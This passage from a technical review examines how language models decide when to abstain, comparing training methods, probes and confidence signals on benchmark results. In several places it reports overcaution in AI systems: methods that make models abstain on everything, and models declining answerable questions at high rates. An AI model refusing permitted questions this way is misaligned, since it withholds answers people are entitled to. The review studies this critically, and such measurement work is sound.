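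D is limited because it depends on what the original model answered. A trained model gives no answer to a question it declines, so if training has taught it the answer, D still counts the abstention as justified.

### TruthRL compared with a threshold

Zhang and colleagues applied the formula to TruthRL, a training method that penalizes wrong answers but not abstentions. They tested Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on three sets of factual questions, Natural Questions, PopQA and TriviaQA. They compared each trained model with its version from before TruthRL training, using a confidence threshold to make the earlier version answer the same share of questions. The table gives averages over the nine combinations of model and question set. The first row is calculated from the paper's error rates.

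| Method | Withheld answers that were wrong (D) | Gain from better answers (A) |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding at random | about 55% | 0 |
| Mean log-probability | 59.5% | 0 |
| P(True) | 74.8% | 0 |
| Semantic entropy | 84.6% | 0 |
| TruthRL | 84.3% | 5.1 points |

Semantic entropy picks out errors as well as TruthRL does, without any training. TruthRL still has the lower risk, at 26.9% compared with 31.3%, but its better answers account for slightly more than the whole difference. TruthRL appears to have learned a great deal about its own errors when compared with mean log-probability, but mean log-probability is barely better than chance here.

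If TruthRL's advantage comes from its answers, training for accuracy alone should produce the same advantage. To test this, Zhang and colleagues trained the same models with a reward of +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, then fitted a probe to detect the remaining errors. At matched coverage, the accuracy-trained models with the probe had a lower risk than TruthRL in 17 of 27 comparisons, by 1.5 percentage points on average.

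The results behind that average differ greatly between models. The combination beat TruthRL in all nine comparisons on Qwen3-8B, by about 5 points on average, but in only eight of the 18 on the other two models, where its mean risk was 0.3 points higher than TruthRL's. The 27 comparisons also come from only nine pairings of model and question set, each with three versions of TruthRL that usually had similar coverage. The evidence that separate training and selection can match TruthRL is stronger than the evidence that they beat it.

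Zhang and colleagues also fitted a probe to the answers that TruthRL's Qwen3-8B chose to give. On Natural Questions and PopQA, this sometimes worked better at low coverage than accuracy training with a probe, but it worked worse near TruthRL's own coverage. The probe could only withhold more answers, because the model had written no answers to the questions it declined.

The language model that graded the test answers agreed with human graders on 91% of 300 outputs. In 25 of the 27 disagreements, it marked a correct answer wrong, so the reported risks are probably too high. The agreement rate was similar before and after training, so grading errors are unlikely to explain the result of the main comparison. But all three models have 7 or 8 billion parameters and answered short factual questions without access to documents. Larger models and longer tasks could give different results.

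### R-Tuning and UCPO at matched coverage

The other two abstention methods in the study did worse than a threshold on the original model. The average risks below are comparable only within a row, because coverage differs between rows.

| Trained method | Its own risk | Original model, semantic entropy | Original model, probe | Accuracy training, then probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 23.6% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
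| TruthRL | 26.9% | 31.3% | 31.5% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 24.6% | 26.1% | 22.6% |

Accuracy training with a probe beat R-Tuning by 8.1 points and UCPO by 9.4 points. R-Tuning teaches a model to add "I am sure" or "I am unsure" to its answers.

Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2026) designed UCPO, a reinforcement learning method, to prevent both total refusal and overconfidence. They trained models with a reward of 0 for a wrong answer, 1 for a right answer, and a fixed value in between for abstaining. On mathematics, abstention rewards of 0.5 or more made Llama 3.1 8B, which got few problems right, abstain on everything. Qwen3-8B, which got most problems right, almost never abstained.

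Their method compares right and wrong responses only with each other. An abstention then receives the advantage of a right answer multiplied by

γ = f_w/(f_a + f_w) × (1 − f_a) − f_r/(f_r + f_w) × f_a

where f_r, f_w and f_a are the shares of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions in the group. The first term encourages abstention when errors are common, and the second discourages it when the model often succeeds.

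In a group with four right answers, two wrong ones and two abstentions, γ is 0.21 and the advantage of a right answer is 0.71, so an abstention gets an advantage of 0.15. TruthRL would give it −0.30. UCPO therefore makes abstention more likely on a question that the model gets right two-thirds of the time when it answers.

This push stops when γ reaches zero. With large groups, the formula above puts that point where the model declines such a question about 36% of the time, or about 53% if the model is right in only one of three attempts. The paper doesn't include this calculation. Under Chow's rule with a penalty of 1, the model would always answer the first question and always decline the second. UCPO instead pushes it towards declining both some of the time, at fairly similar rates, which would weaken its ability to separate likely errors from likely successes.

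The results on PopQA fit this explanation. Qwen3-8B trained with UCPO answered 41% of the questions and got 71.6% of those wrong. The original model would have got about 78% wrong if it had answered every question. Using semantic entropy to choose which questions to answer reduced that error rate to 51.6% at the same coverage.

Zeng and colleagues originally tested UCPO on mathematics and multiple-choice questions. Accuracy on answered questions rose from 43.9% to 58.6% for Llama 3.1 8B on the multiple-choice tests, and from 75.5% to 79.6% for Qwen3-8B on mathematics. These gains don't account for differences in the share of questions answered. But Zhang and colleagues' version may understate what the method can do, because it used five responses per question instead of the original eight, and UCPO's estimates are noisier in small groups.

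### Coverage that barely responds to the reward

A model that compared its chance of being right with a threshold would answer fewer questions as the reward for abstaining rose. Zhang and colleagues trained TruthRL with abstention rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 (Chow thresholds of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75). In eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset, coverage differed by less than five percentage points across the three rewards. For Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA, coverage was 73.9%, 72.7% and 72.7%.

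They also tried lower rewards for abstaining with that model. At −1, where an abstention scores the same as an error, the model answered nearly everything. At −0.9, where the threshold is only 0.05, coverage dropped abruptly, and raising the reward further had little or no consistent effect.

This pattern suggests that training with the reward leads the model to decline some questions without setting how sure it must be before it answers. The pattern would also make sense if the chance of being right were almost always below 0.25 or above 0.75, but a model that followed a threshold of 0.75 would get at least 75% of its answers right on average. In six of the nine combinations, the model trained with a reward of 0.5 got less than 75% right.

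The effect may depend on the task. In Wei and colleagues' experiments with retrieved documents, the same three rewards moved the share of abstentions from 15% to 34%.

### Correctness and familiarity

Two signals can give the same confidence on every question in a test even if one depends on how likely the answer is to be right and the other on how familiar the subject is. This can happen when the model is right about every familiar subject in the test and wrong about every unfamiliar one. AUROC, calibration error and the risk–coverage curve are then identical for both signals, and more questions of the same kind would not separate them. Training can also change a model's confidence without changing its answers, a possibility Rabanser examines, so accuracy alone does not establish that confidence still tracks error.

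Wrong answers about familiar subjects would distinguish the two signals, as would right answers about unfamiliar subjects, for example when the prompt contains a document with the answer. A more controlled test varies the answer to a fixed question, so familiarity with the subject stays the same and only a signal that depends on the answer can change.

In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) collected errors about familiar subjects. A model may correctly complete "Barack Obama studied in the city of" with "Chicago", then use the same association to say he was born there. To find such errors, they blocked the model's access to the subject's name while it produced the answer and measured how much its output probabilities changed. They classified an error as driven by an association with the subject if the change was larger than the average for correct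 answers.

On LLaMA-3-8B, a model from 2024, detection methods had an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.93 for errors without a strong association, but only 0.48 to 0.69 for errors with one. When trained to refuse, the model learned to refuse 82% of the questions behind errors without a strong association, but only 33% of those behind errors with one.

A single score over all errors would largely hide this failure, because only 16% of the model's errors came from strong associations. A signal with an AUROC of 0.90 on the other errors and 0.60 on these would score 0.85 overall. Strong associations accounted for about 1% of errors for the subjects with the fewest Wikipedia page views and about 29% for those with the most. An operator whose users mostly ask about well-known people could therefore get a much weaker signal than the overall score suggests.

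*Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) compares models' confidence in different answers to the same question. Models gave the reference answer only 0.056 more confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, than a wrong answer written by another model. On questions that a model had got wrong, it gave its own wrong answer about as much confidence as the right one. A model's preference for its own answer may come from the answer's agreement with the model's prior beliefs rather than from recognizing its own writing.

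A signal could also respond to a question's general difficulty. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) separates a model's confidence in its own answer from difficulty, which it estimates from a population's responses. A signal that followed only difficulty could still rank a model's errors well, but it would refer questions that the receiver is also likely to get wrong.

There is evidence that stated confidence measures more than this. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) compared right and wrong attempts at questions of equal difficulty, using four models and nine benchmarks. Stated confidence separated them with an average AUROC of 0.74, and 0.78 on agentic tasks. A model that has worked through a problem may have evidence of where its attempt went wrong. It has less evidence when it rates a short answer supplied by someone else, which could explain much of the difference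 from the fixed-question test.

### Correctness and commitment

Another possibility is that stated confidence reflects how ready a model is to stand by its answer. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) tested this in two phases. In the first, the model answered a question and then stated its confidence in a separate step. In the second, it saw its answer again and chose whether to show it to a fictitious user or replace it with "I don't know". The prompts in the first phase didn't mention this choice.

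Kumaran then calculated two AUROCs for the same confidence scores. The first measures how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones, and the second measures how well they separate answers the model later kept from those it withheld. The decision–truth gap is the second AUROC minus the first.

The first experiments tested Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen3 235B on two sets of multiple-choice questions, without written reasoning. The median gap was 0.13 for confidence stated on a ten-step verbal scale and 0.02 for confidence calculated from the probabilities of the answer options. The option probabilities were also better at ranking right answers above wrong ones, with AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.80, compared with 0.51 to 0.68 for stated confidence. Four reasoning models, tested on four question sets, had a median gap of 0.16 for stated confidence.

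A positive gap can arise even when stated confidence is only an estimate of correctness. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model reports 0.9 on half its answers and 0.6 on the rest, and later keeps only the answers at 0.9. Its confidence predicts which answers it keeps with an AUROC of 1, but predicts correctness with an AUROC of only 0.70, because some of the answers at 0.9 are wrong and many of those at 0.6 are right. The gap is therefore 0.30.

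Kumaran tries to rule out this problem by removing the part of stated confidence that the option probabilities can predict. The remainder still predicted the later choice (median AUROC 0.64) but predicted correctness only at about chance (0.49). Kumaran argues that if stated confidence were only a noisy estimate of correctness, the remainder would be noise and predict neither.

That argument holds only if the noise affects only the report. If the model misjudges its answer, and both its report and its later choice depend on that judgement, the error will predict the choice without predicting correctness. The test therefore can't distinguish a readiness to commit from a shared error of judgement. Either way, part of the stated confidence gives an operator no information about whether the answer is right.

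Kumaran also fitted probes to Gemma 4's hidden state just after it answered and before it received the second prompt. A probe for the later choice reached an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.66 for correctness. Before the model answered, the figures were 0.68 and 0.53, so most of the information about the choice appeared with the answer. Some difference between the two probes is expected, because the model's computation determines its choice, while correctness depends on facts outside the model.

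To test cause and effect, Kumaran took the direction in Gemma 4's hidden states that separated high from low stated confidence, and removed the part it shared with the option probabilities. Pushing the hidden state towards low confidence along the remaining direction made the model withhold more answers. This is good evidence that the choice to withhold an answer depends on something related to stated confidence that the option probabilities don't capture.

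Kumaran found that the models withheld wrong answers more often than right ones in every combination of model and dataset, and does not claim that stated confidence is useless for finding errors. In reasoning models, stated confidence ranked answers better than option probabilities did in four of the seven cases with both measures, perhaps because most of the uncertainty lies in the reasoning rather than the final token.

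The study also prompted existing models for their confidence, without further training. RLCR rewards models for reporting confidence that matches their correctness, which might reduce the gap. A lower ECE alone would not be enough to establish this, but running the two-phase test before and after RLCR would measure any change directly.

### The commit–abstain circuit

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for the parts of a model that determine whether it answers or abstains. They studied ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, on questions with no definite answer and questions whose accompanying text lacked the necessary information. Just before the model wrote its first token, they took the highest score among tokens that begin an answer and subtracted the highest score among tokens that begin an abstention. The sign of this margin correctly predicted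 whether the model would answer or abstain in 97.6% of cases.

The margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.811, but it favoured answering 27% of the unanswerable ones. The models often answered unanswerable questions even though they had useful information about whether a question was answerable.

To find the components responsible, Nguyen and colleagues attached an adjustable gate to each attention head, which moves information between tokens, and to each feed-forward sublayer, which processes each token separately. They trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones, then pushed all the gates to open or close. The circuit consists of the components whose gates stayed open or closed despite this pressure, a median of 5.2% of all components. Components that favour answering were generally in earlier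 layers than those that favour abstaining, and Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the later components often correct the earlier ones too weakly.

Removing the components that favour abstaining made the models answer more often but lowered the margin's AUROC by only 0.03. These components mostly shift the decision threshold. Removing the components that favour answering lowered the AUROC by 0.17, compared with 0.07 for randomly chosen components, so they contain much of the information that separates the two kinds of question. Surprisingly, removing the components that favour answering also made the models answer more often, so the name "commitment-promoting" is misleading if it suggests that they only push towards an answer.

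Strengthening either group reduced one kind of error but increased another. When Nguyen and colleagues moderately amplified the components that favour abstaining, the rate of answering unanswerable questions fell from 29.6% to 19.7%, but the rate of declining answerable ones rose from 32.0% to 41.5%. An operator could get a similar trade-off by moving a threshold.

A small classifier that used each circuit component separately had an AUROC of 0.864, compared with 0.782 for the margin on the same test questions. It declined only 12.7% of answerable questions, and its accuracy at deciding when to answer was 12.2 percentage points higher than the margin's. Some of that accuracy gain may come from choosing the threshold on labelled data, but the higher AUROC means the final margin loses information the individual components contain. The classifier also improved accuracy on two question sets it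 was not trained on.

The labels in this study mark whether a question is answerable, not whether the model's answer is right. A question about Obama's birthplace is answerable, and the circuit could promote an answer whether the model then writes "Honolulu" or "Chicago". To test whether the circuit also detects wrong answers, researchers would have to compare its activity before right and wrong answers to answerable questions.

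## Inputs unlike the training data

An operator sets a threshold using questions with known answers, but users will ask other questions. These can differ from the operator's questions in several ways:

- The subject may be new. A signal developed on film trivia may have to judge answers about contract law.
- The questions may be harder versions of a familiar kind, such as graduate-level chemistry after school science.
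- The question may have no answer. A user may ask how many tablets make up a 500 mg dose without giving the strength of the tablets.
- The wording or format may change. A question may arrive as multiple choice, with "Cannot be determined" among the options.

Knowing that an input is unusual is not enough to decide what to do with it. A stronger model might be able to answer the question about contract law or chemistry, but only the user can supply the strength of the tablets, and a question in a new format may not need referral.

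### Unusual inputs and wrong answers

Suppose users ask 900 questions on familiar subjects and 100 on new ones. The model answers 90% of the familiar questions correctly and 60% of the new ones. A signal that perfectly detects new subjects refers all 100 new questions, which removes 40 of the 130 wrong answers. The error rate among the answers that remain is 10%, down only from 13%, and 60 right answers go to the receiver unnecessarily. The signal has an AUROC of 1 for telling new subjects from familiar ones, but only 0.62 for telling right answers from wrong ones.

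A good detector of unusual inputs can be worse than plain confidence (the softmax response) at finding mistakes. *OpenMix* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) compared several confidence scores for an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10. The energy score, which combines the classifier's raw scores for all classes, was slightly better than the softmax response at detecting unrelated images (AUROC 0.912 against 0.899), but clearly worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones (0.847 against 0.901).

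### Outlier Exposure and ordinary mistakes

Outlier Exposure applies the uniform target only to unrelated images. It doesn't teach a classifier which cats it will mistake for dogs, because ordinary training still pushes the classifier towards full confidence in the label "cat" for every cat image. Any drop in the classifier's confidence in its mistakes is a side effect.

Zhu and colleagues tested for this side effect with three kinds of network. The table gives AUROCs without and with Outlier Exposure. The first four columns of scores measure how well the networks rank right answers above wrong ones, and the last two measure how well they detect unrelated images.

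| Network | Mistakes, CIFAR-10: without | with | Mistakes, CIFAR-100: without | with | Unrelated images, CIFAR-10: without | with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet110 | 0.901 | 0.900 | 0.849 | 0.838 | 0.899 | 0.980 |
| WideResNet | 0.931 | 0.931 | 0.885 | 0.864 | 0.923 | 0.986 |
| DenseNet | 0.931 | 0.914 | 0.862 | 0.843 | 0.916 | 0.982 |

Outlier Exposure greatly improved the detection of unrelated images but did not help any network distinguish its own mistakes from its correct predictions. On CIFAR-10, the changes for ResNet110 and WideResNet were smaller than the variation between training runs. The harm was clearer on CIFAR-100, where AUROC fell for all three networks by more than that variation.

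AUROC can also stay nearly constant while performance changes at the threshold an operator uses. On CIFAR-10, a threshold that kept 95% of WideResNet's right answers also kept 30% of its wrong answers without Outlier Exposure and 39% with it.

Zhu and colleagues trace the harm to the network's features, the internal values it computes before it chooses a class. They divided the average distance between images of the same class by the average distance between classes. Outlier Exposure lowered this ratio, so each class formed a tighter cluster relative to the space between clusters. That leaves more room for unrelated images to fall outside every cluster. But a misclassified image tends to lie close to the correctly classified images of the wrong class, and a tighter cluster makes the two harder to tell apart. Outlier Exposure also lowered the network's confidence in its right answers. These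 measurements are consistent with the explanation but don't prove that tighter clusters cause worse ranking.

Their own method, OpenMix, replaces the uniform target with an extra "reject" class and blends each outlier with an ordinary image. A blend of 70% cat and 30% outlier has a target of 0.7 for "cat" and 0.3 for "reject". With ResNet110 on CIFAR-10, this raised the AUROC for detecting mistakes from 0.901 to 0.921. When the researchers blended images the same way but spread the 0.3 evenly over the ordinary classes, AUROC fell to 0.871. This is the paper's most direct evidence against the uniform target, because the two versions differ mainly in the target.

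OpenMix is worse than Outlier Exposure at detecting unrelated images, with an AUROC of 0.932 against 0.980 for the same type of network. A developer may therefore have to choose between them based on whether unrelated inputs or ordinary mistakes do more damage.

The paper also shows how much worse a signal can get at detecting mistakes when only the quality of the input changes. The ordinary ResNet110's AUROC for detecting mistakes was 0.901 on clean images but averaged 0.733 across 15 kinds of severe distortion. OpenMix raised that average to 0.804. All these results come from image classifiers. They are a reason to check language models for the same problems, but the problems could be larger or smaller there.

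### Choosing better data for the uniform target

Choi, Tajwar and colleagues (2023), in *Conservative Prediction via Data-Driven Confidence Minimization* (DCM), keep the uniform target but apply it to different data. The first version of their method detects unusual inputs and uses unlabelled data from the setting where the classifier will be used, such as scans from a new hospital. The version for catching mistakes instead uses labelled examples, held out from training, that the classifier got wrong.

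Such data also include ordinary inputs, which the classifier should be confident about. Choi and colleagues explain why training on them does little harm. The labelled training data move the classifier's output for ordinary inputs back towards the right class, but nothing does this for unusual inputs. Suppose there are ten classes, the uniform target has DCM's usual weight of 0.5, and an ordinary input appears equally often in both datasets. The best output for that input then gives the right class a probability of (1 + 0.5 × 0.1)/1.5 = 0.70. The best output for an unusual input gives every class 0.10, so a threshold between the two values separates ordinary inputs from unusual ones.

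The proof assumes that ordinary and unusual inputs don't lie close together, so it gives no guarantee for a misclassified cat that looks much like the cats the classifier gets right.

With CIFAR-100 as the ordinary data, DCM detected four kinds of unrelated image with an average AUROC of 0.992, compared with 0.811 for Outlier Exposure. But DCM's training had included unlabelled images of the same four kinds, and accuracy on ordinary images fell from 73.9% to 71.2%. In a harder test, which treated half the CIFAR-100 classes as ordinary and the other half as unusual, DCM did no better than a classifier without it, with AUROCs of 0.743 and 0.754 respectively.

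The fairest comparison for catching mistakes is with ordinary fine-tuning on the same held-out examples. The table shows percentage accuracy on all images and on the 90% with the highest confidence.

| Test images | Fine-tuning: all | Fine-tuning: top 90% | DCM: all | DCM: top 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 96.2 | 99.1 | 94.7 | 98.0 |
| CIFAR-10 with distortions | 57.6 | 61.9 | 59.4 | 64.1 |
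| Tissue samples from new hospitals | 72.8 | 75.4 | 78.7 | 82.5 |
| Satellite images from later years | 51.8 | 56.0 | 51.9 | 56.2 |

Fine-tuning did better on familiar images, while DCM did better on distorted images and images from new hospitals. But most of DCM's lead came from more accurate answers. On distorted images, it led by 1.8 points before any abstention and by 2.2 points at 90% coverage. About 83% of the answers it withheld were wrong, compared with 81% for fine-tuning, so the two signals were almost equally good at identifying errors.

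The hospital results should be treated with caution because some of the paper's other figures for that dataset cannot be right. For images from the training hospitals, the paper reports that DCM's accuracy was 80.6% on all images and 98.6% at 90% coverage. Withholding 10% of the answers could raise accuracy from 80.6% to at most 89.6%, even if every withheld answer were wrong.

Research on language models had already shown the value of learning from errors on unfamiliar data. In *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (2020), Kamath, Jia and Liang trained a model on questions about Wikipedia passages and tested it on a mixture of such questions and questions from other datasets. They also trained a classifier to predict the model's errors, partly on errors from a dataset that was not in the test. With this classifier, the system could answer 56% of the questions at 80% accuracy,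 compared with 48% when it relied on the model's own probabilities.

Choi and colleagues included a classifier of this kind in their comparisons, trained only on familiar images. On distorted images, it gave an accuracy of 72.8% averaged over all coverages, compared with 70.1% for ordinary confidence, but it made no difference at 90% coverage. Training on errors from familiar data can therefore help somewhat on unfamiliar data, though not necessarily at the coverage an operator needs.

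### Harder questions and the shortage of mistakes

Methods that learn from a model's errors have few examples to learn from when the model is right on nearly all its training data. Zhu and colleagues wanted to compare OpenMix with a method that learns from misclassified training images, but their main networks produced too few of them, so they made the comparison on an older network, VGG-16.

Hager and colleagues studied this shortage in language models. They fitted probes on 1,000 easy questions about science and common sense, filtered so that even a small model could answer them. All three models studied got over 90% of these questions right. The researchers then tested the probes on ARC-Easy (school science), the science and mathematics questions of MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), and 198 questions from GPQA.

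The researchers compared ordinary probes with probes fitted to damaged copies of the models. They damaged the copies by dropout or by unlearning, and used 11,679 science questions for the unlearning. Too little damage produces few mistakes, while too much makes the copy's hidden states unlike the original's. They chose the amount of damage using only easy questions, by looking for the probe whose confidence varied most across them.

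The table covers probes that read the hidden state after the answer. Its values are averages over the three original, undamaged models, calculated from the paper's figures.

| Test | Accuracy | ECE: ordinary probe | ECE: unlearning | ECE: dropout | AUROC: ordinary probe | AUROC: unlearning | AUROC: dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 96% | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
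| MMLU-Pro | 52% | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPQA | 37% | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.58 |

Both kinds of damage improved calibration on the hard questions, roughly halving the ECE on MMLU-Pro and cutting it by about 40% on GPQA. On ARC-Easy, dropout made calibration worse for two of the three models. For Phi-4, which got 98% of those questions right, the ECE rose from 0.008 to 0.181. An operator whose users mostly ask easy questions would therefore refer many correct answers at a threshold of, say, 0.9.

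Ranking did not improve for these probes, whose average AUROC on both hard tests was lower with unlearning or dropout than without. Dropout did better with probes that read the hidden state before the answer, raising AUROC in five of six cases, though never above 0.60. Hager and colleagues acknowledge that their method works much like recalibration, with the advantage that it needs no hard questions. It helps an operator who applies Chow's rule directly to the probe's probabilities, but one who refers a fixed share of questions would gain little or nothing.

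The damaged-model probes still need much correction despite the calibration gain. In four of the six combinations of model and hard test, both have worse Brier scores than a probe that always reports the model's accuracy on that test.

The ordinary probe's signal carries over only partly to harder questions, with its average AUROC falling from 0.81 to 0.72 to 0.59. Part of the drop on GPQA is probably unavoidable. The questions have four options, so a model that guesses gets a quarter right by luck, and no signal can pick out lucky guesses. Gemma 3 12B got 32% right, and its probe ranked answers no better than chance. Because the GPQA sample is small, each model's AUROC on it has a standard error of about 0.04 to 0.05.

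Signals sometimes rank answers about as well on new datasets as on familiar ones. RLCR's confidence reports had almost the same AUROC on unfamiliar questions, although their ECE rose sevenfold. However, not all of those questions were harder than the training questions.

### Questions with no answer

Sometimes a model should decline to answer because a question has no definite answer, however much the model knows. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 such questions, mixed with answerable ones. The datasets cover unknown answers, false premises, out-of-date information, subjective questions, and questions that leave out part of the context or the user's intention. The researchers made some of the datasets by deleting everything before the final question in problems from GSM8K, GPQA and MMLU.

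The study tested 20 models and measured recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained. Asking for clarification, pointing out a false premise or adding a clear caveat all counted as abstaining. A small language model judged the replies and agreed with human labels in 88% of cases.

Recall depended heavily on the kind of question. It was almost perfect on a set of questions about things nobody knows, and almost zero on medical questions with the patient's details removed. Subjective questions and questions with false premises were also difficult.

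Kirichenko and colleagues found that larger models had barely better recall. The Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters averaged 0.66, 0.64 and 0.68. Kirichenko and colleagues also tested Tülu 3, an open model, at several stages of its training. Fine-tuning on instructions and human preferences improved recall on most kinds of question but lowered it on those with missing context, possibly because such questions were rare in the fine-tuning data.

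It is also unclear how well training on difficult questions prepares a model for unanswerable ones. Pan and colleagues trained their models only on questions with reference answers. Their main comparison on AbstentionBench covers only trained models, so it doesn't measure how much abstention the training added. The choice of model mattered more than the training method on a set of mathematics problems with missing information, where every trained version of Qwen3-8B had an F1 above 90 and the versions of Llama 3.1 8B scored about 75 to 79.

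### How reasoning training affects abstention

Kirichenko and colleagues found that two models trained to reason at length before answering had lower recall, but higher accuracy, than the models they were made from. Average recall fell from 0.66 for Llama 3.3 70B to 0.46 for DeepSeek R1 Distill, while accuracy rose from 0.78 to 0.81. Recall fell from 0.71 for Qwen2.5 32B to 0.43 for s1.1, while accuracy rose from 0.75 to 0.80. The paper describes the average drop in recall as 24%, but it is 24 percentage points. Relative to the starting values, recall fell by 30% and 39%.

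Recall also did not improve when the researchers let s1.1 reason for up to 4,096 tokens instead of 512. It stayed level on one set of mathematics problems and fell on another, although accuracy improved. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed.

Kirichenko and colleagues conclude that these models are fundamentally unable to reason about uncertainty. Lower abstention recall is not enough to show this, because recall also falls when a model becomes more willing to answer. Some of their own evidence favours greater willingness to answer as the explanation. The models often expressed doubt in their reasoning but still gave a definite answer, and a system prompt describing when to abstain raised recall with little loss of precision. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models internally represent whether a problem can be solved but fail to act on that information.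 To distinguish between the two explanations, researchers would need to compare models at equal rates of abstention on answerable questions.

*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, September 2026) repeated the comparison with six pairs of open models. The gap between answering well and abstaining well was again larger in the reasoning models. On unanswerable questions, these models identified the missing information within about the first quarter of their reasoning, and much of the rest may have been redundant.

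Tsvilodub and colleagues also found that people abstained more reliably than any of the reasoning models. But the task was easier for the people, who saw examples and then chose between "Answerable" and "Not definitively answerable". The models got only a warning that information might be missing and had to point out the problem in their own words.

To fix this, they trained the model with a reward that penalizes reasoning after it has determined whether crucial information is missing. This improved abstention by 14.7% on average and shortened the reasoning by 44%. The training and test questions were different but came from the same two benchmarks, so the result doesn't show that the improvement extends to new kinds of questions.

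Another approach uses expressions of doubt in a model's reasoning as the signal, without retraining the model. In *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 102 expressions, such as "without the details", that were typical of reasoning about unanswerable problems. In one version, the system calculates the rate of these expressions per token after every 250 tokens and stops the model if the rate exceeds a threshold.

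To set the threshold, the operator runs the model on answerable problems and records the highest value reached on each. With 99 problems and a limit of 5% false alarms, the threshold is the 95th smallest of these values. A new answerable problem from the same distribution then has at most a 5% chance of being stopped. The operator needs no examples of unanswerable questions, so the method works even when few examples of mistakes are available.

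The guarantee doesn't cover a change in the kind of answerable problem, or how many unanswerable problems the system will catch. Xie and colleagues therefore tested the method on different problems from those used to set the threshold. They report good results, especially in mathematics, and found that thresholds on entropy were unreliable when the problems changed.

### Changes in wording and format

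A model's error signal can do well on a test because the model has learned how people phrase certain questions. In *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025), researchers fine-tuned models to decline questions about a scene when the images didn't contain the answer. The models scored well, but their scores barely changed when the researchers replaced the images with random ones or removed them. A simple classifier that used only the words of the question did as well. The models also gave the same response to the same question in different scenes, so they would wrongly decline some questions that the images could answer.

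Changing the answer format can also cause abstention. *What the Abstention Option Measures* (2026) tested models on multiple-choice questions that all had a right answer, with "Cannot be determined" added as an option. SmolLM2-1.7B, a small open model, chose the added option on 7% of ARC-Challenge questions. A version trained on pairs of preferred and rejected replies chose it on 86.5%, and its accuracy was 49 points lower than without the option. Another trained version chose it on 39% of ARC-Challenge questions but never on a test of common sense, so using only the common-sense test would have missed the problem.

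These were small models, but an October 2026 test of eight leading models found large differences too. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) gave them multiple-choice questions about Arctic science with an option to abstain. When the right answer was among the options, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol abstained on 0.2% of questions, the Gemini models on about 6%, the Claude models on 36% to 48.5%, and ChatGPT Astra on 63%. The researchers then replaced the right answer with a wrong one, which made abstaining the only correct response. Abstention rose by only 5 percentage points on average, and the increase was statistically significant for two models.

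Some of the abstentions in the first condition may have been sensible, because a model that doesn't know the answer has good reason to abstain even when the right option is present. Removing that option wouldn't change its response. But ChatGPT 5.6 Sol almost never abstained in the first condition, and no model's abstention rate rose by more than 11.1 points when the right option was removed, so Sol must have chosen a wrong option on nearly nine in ten of the questions that no longer had a right one.

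Models fail in similar ways when given instructions for robots. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tested six models on tasks that a robot should not carry out as stated. The models abstained on 41.3% of tasks that mentioned a missing object, but on 2.6% of tasks whose instructions could refer to more than one object. GPT 5.4 abstained less often at higher reasoning effort. The researchers suggest that extra reasoning may help a model construct a plausible plan when it should recognize that no valid plan exists.

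## Rare inputs and small groups

Some kinds of input appear in the training data but too rarely for a model to learn a reliable signal for them. Suppose a developer trains a confidence report on 10,000 graded answers, and one question in 1,000 is about a particular disease. The training set then has about ten such questions, and perhaps two of them have wrong answers, too few for the model to learn what those errors have in common. A test set of 1,000 questions has about one, so the developer won't notice the failure either. A detector for new kinds of input may not help, because these questions can look ordinary.

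Rarity can lie in the fact, the group or the error:

- A rare fact is one that the training text states only once or a few times, such as a minor official's birthday.
- A small group is a set of users or cases that make up a small share of all inputs, such as patients with one disease. Their questions may be about well-known facts.
- A rare but costly error, such as a tenfold overdose, can occur even on common inputs.

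### Facts seen once in training

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) links a model's errors to the number of facts that appear exactly once in its training text. The argument covers arbitrary facts, such as what someone ate for lunch last Tuesday, which no rule can predict from other facts. It doesn't cover systematic facts such as sums.

Suppose a million training documents state one fact each, and 200,000 of those facts appear only once. If we remove a document at random, there is a 20% chance that no other document states its fact. So about 20% of new documents should state facts that the training text doesn't contain. This is the Good–Turing estimate, which statisticians have used since 1953.

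A model that predicts text well has to leave about 20% of its probability for statements it has never seen. It can't tell which of these are true, and the false ones vastly outnumber the true ones, so nearly all of that 20% goes to false statements. Kalai and Vempala prove that, with high probability,

share of false statements generated ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − small terms

The small terms shrink as the training text grows and as false alternatives outnumber true ones.

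Miscalibration here means the difference between how often the model generates statements and how often they occur in real text, not the difference between its confidence and its accuracy. A model that only repeated facts from its training would generate no false statements, but its miscalibration would be 20 points. The same would be true of a model that moved the 20% to "I don't know". The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a good abstention signal, but it gives a reason why training on text prediction alone wouldn't produce a model that declines to answer. Kalai and Vempala conclude that models trained only on text prediction may need further training to reduce these errors.

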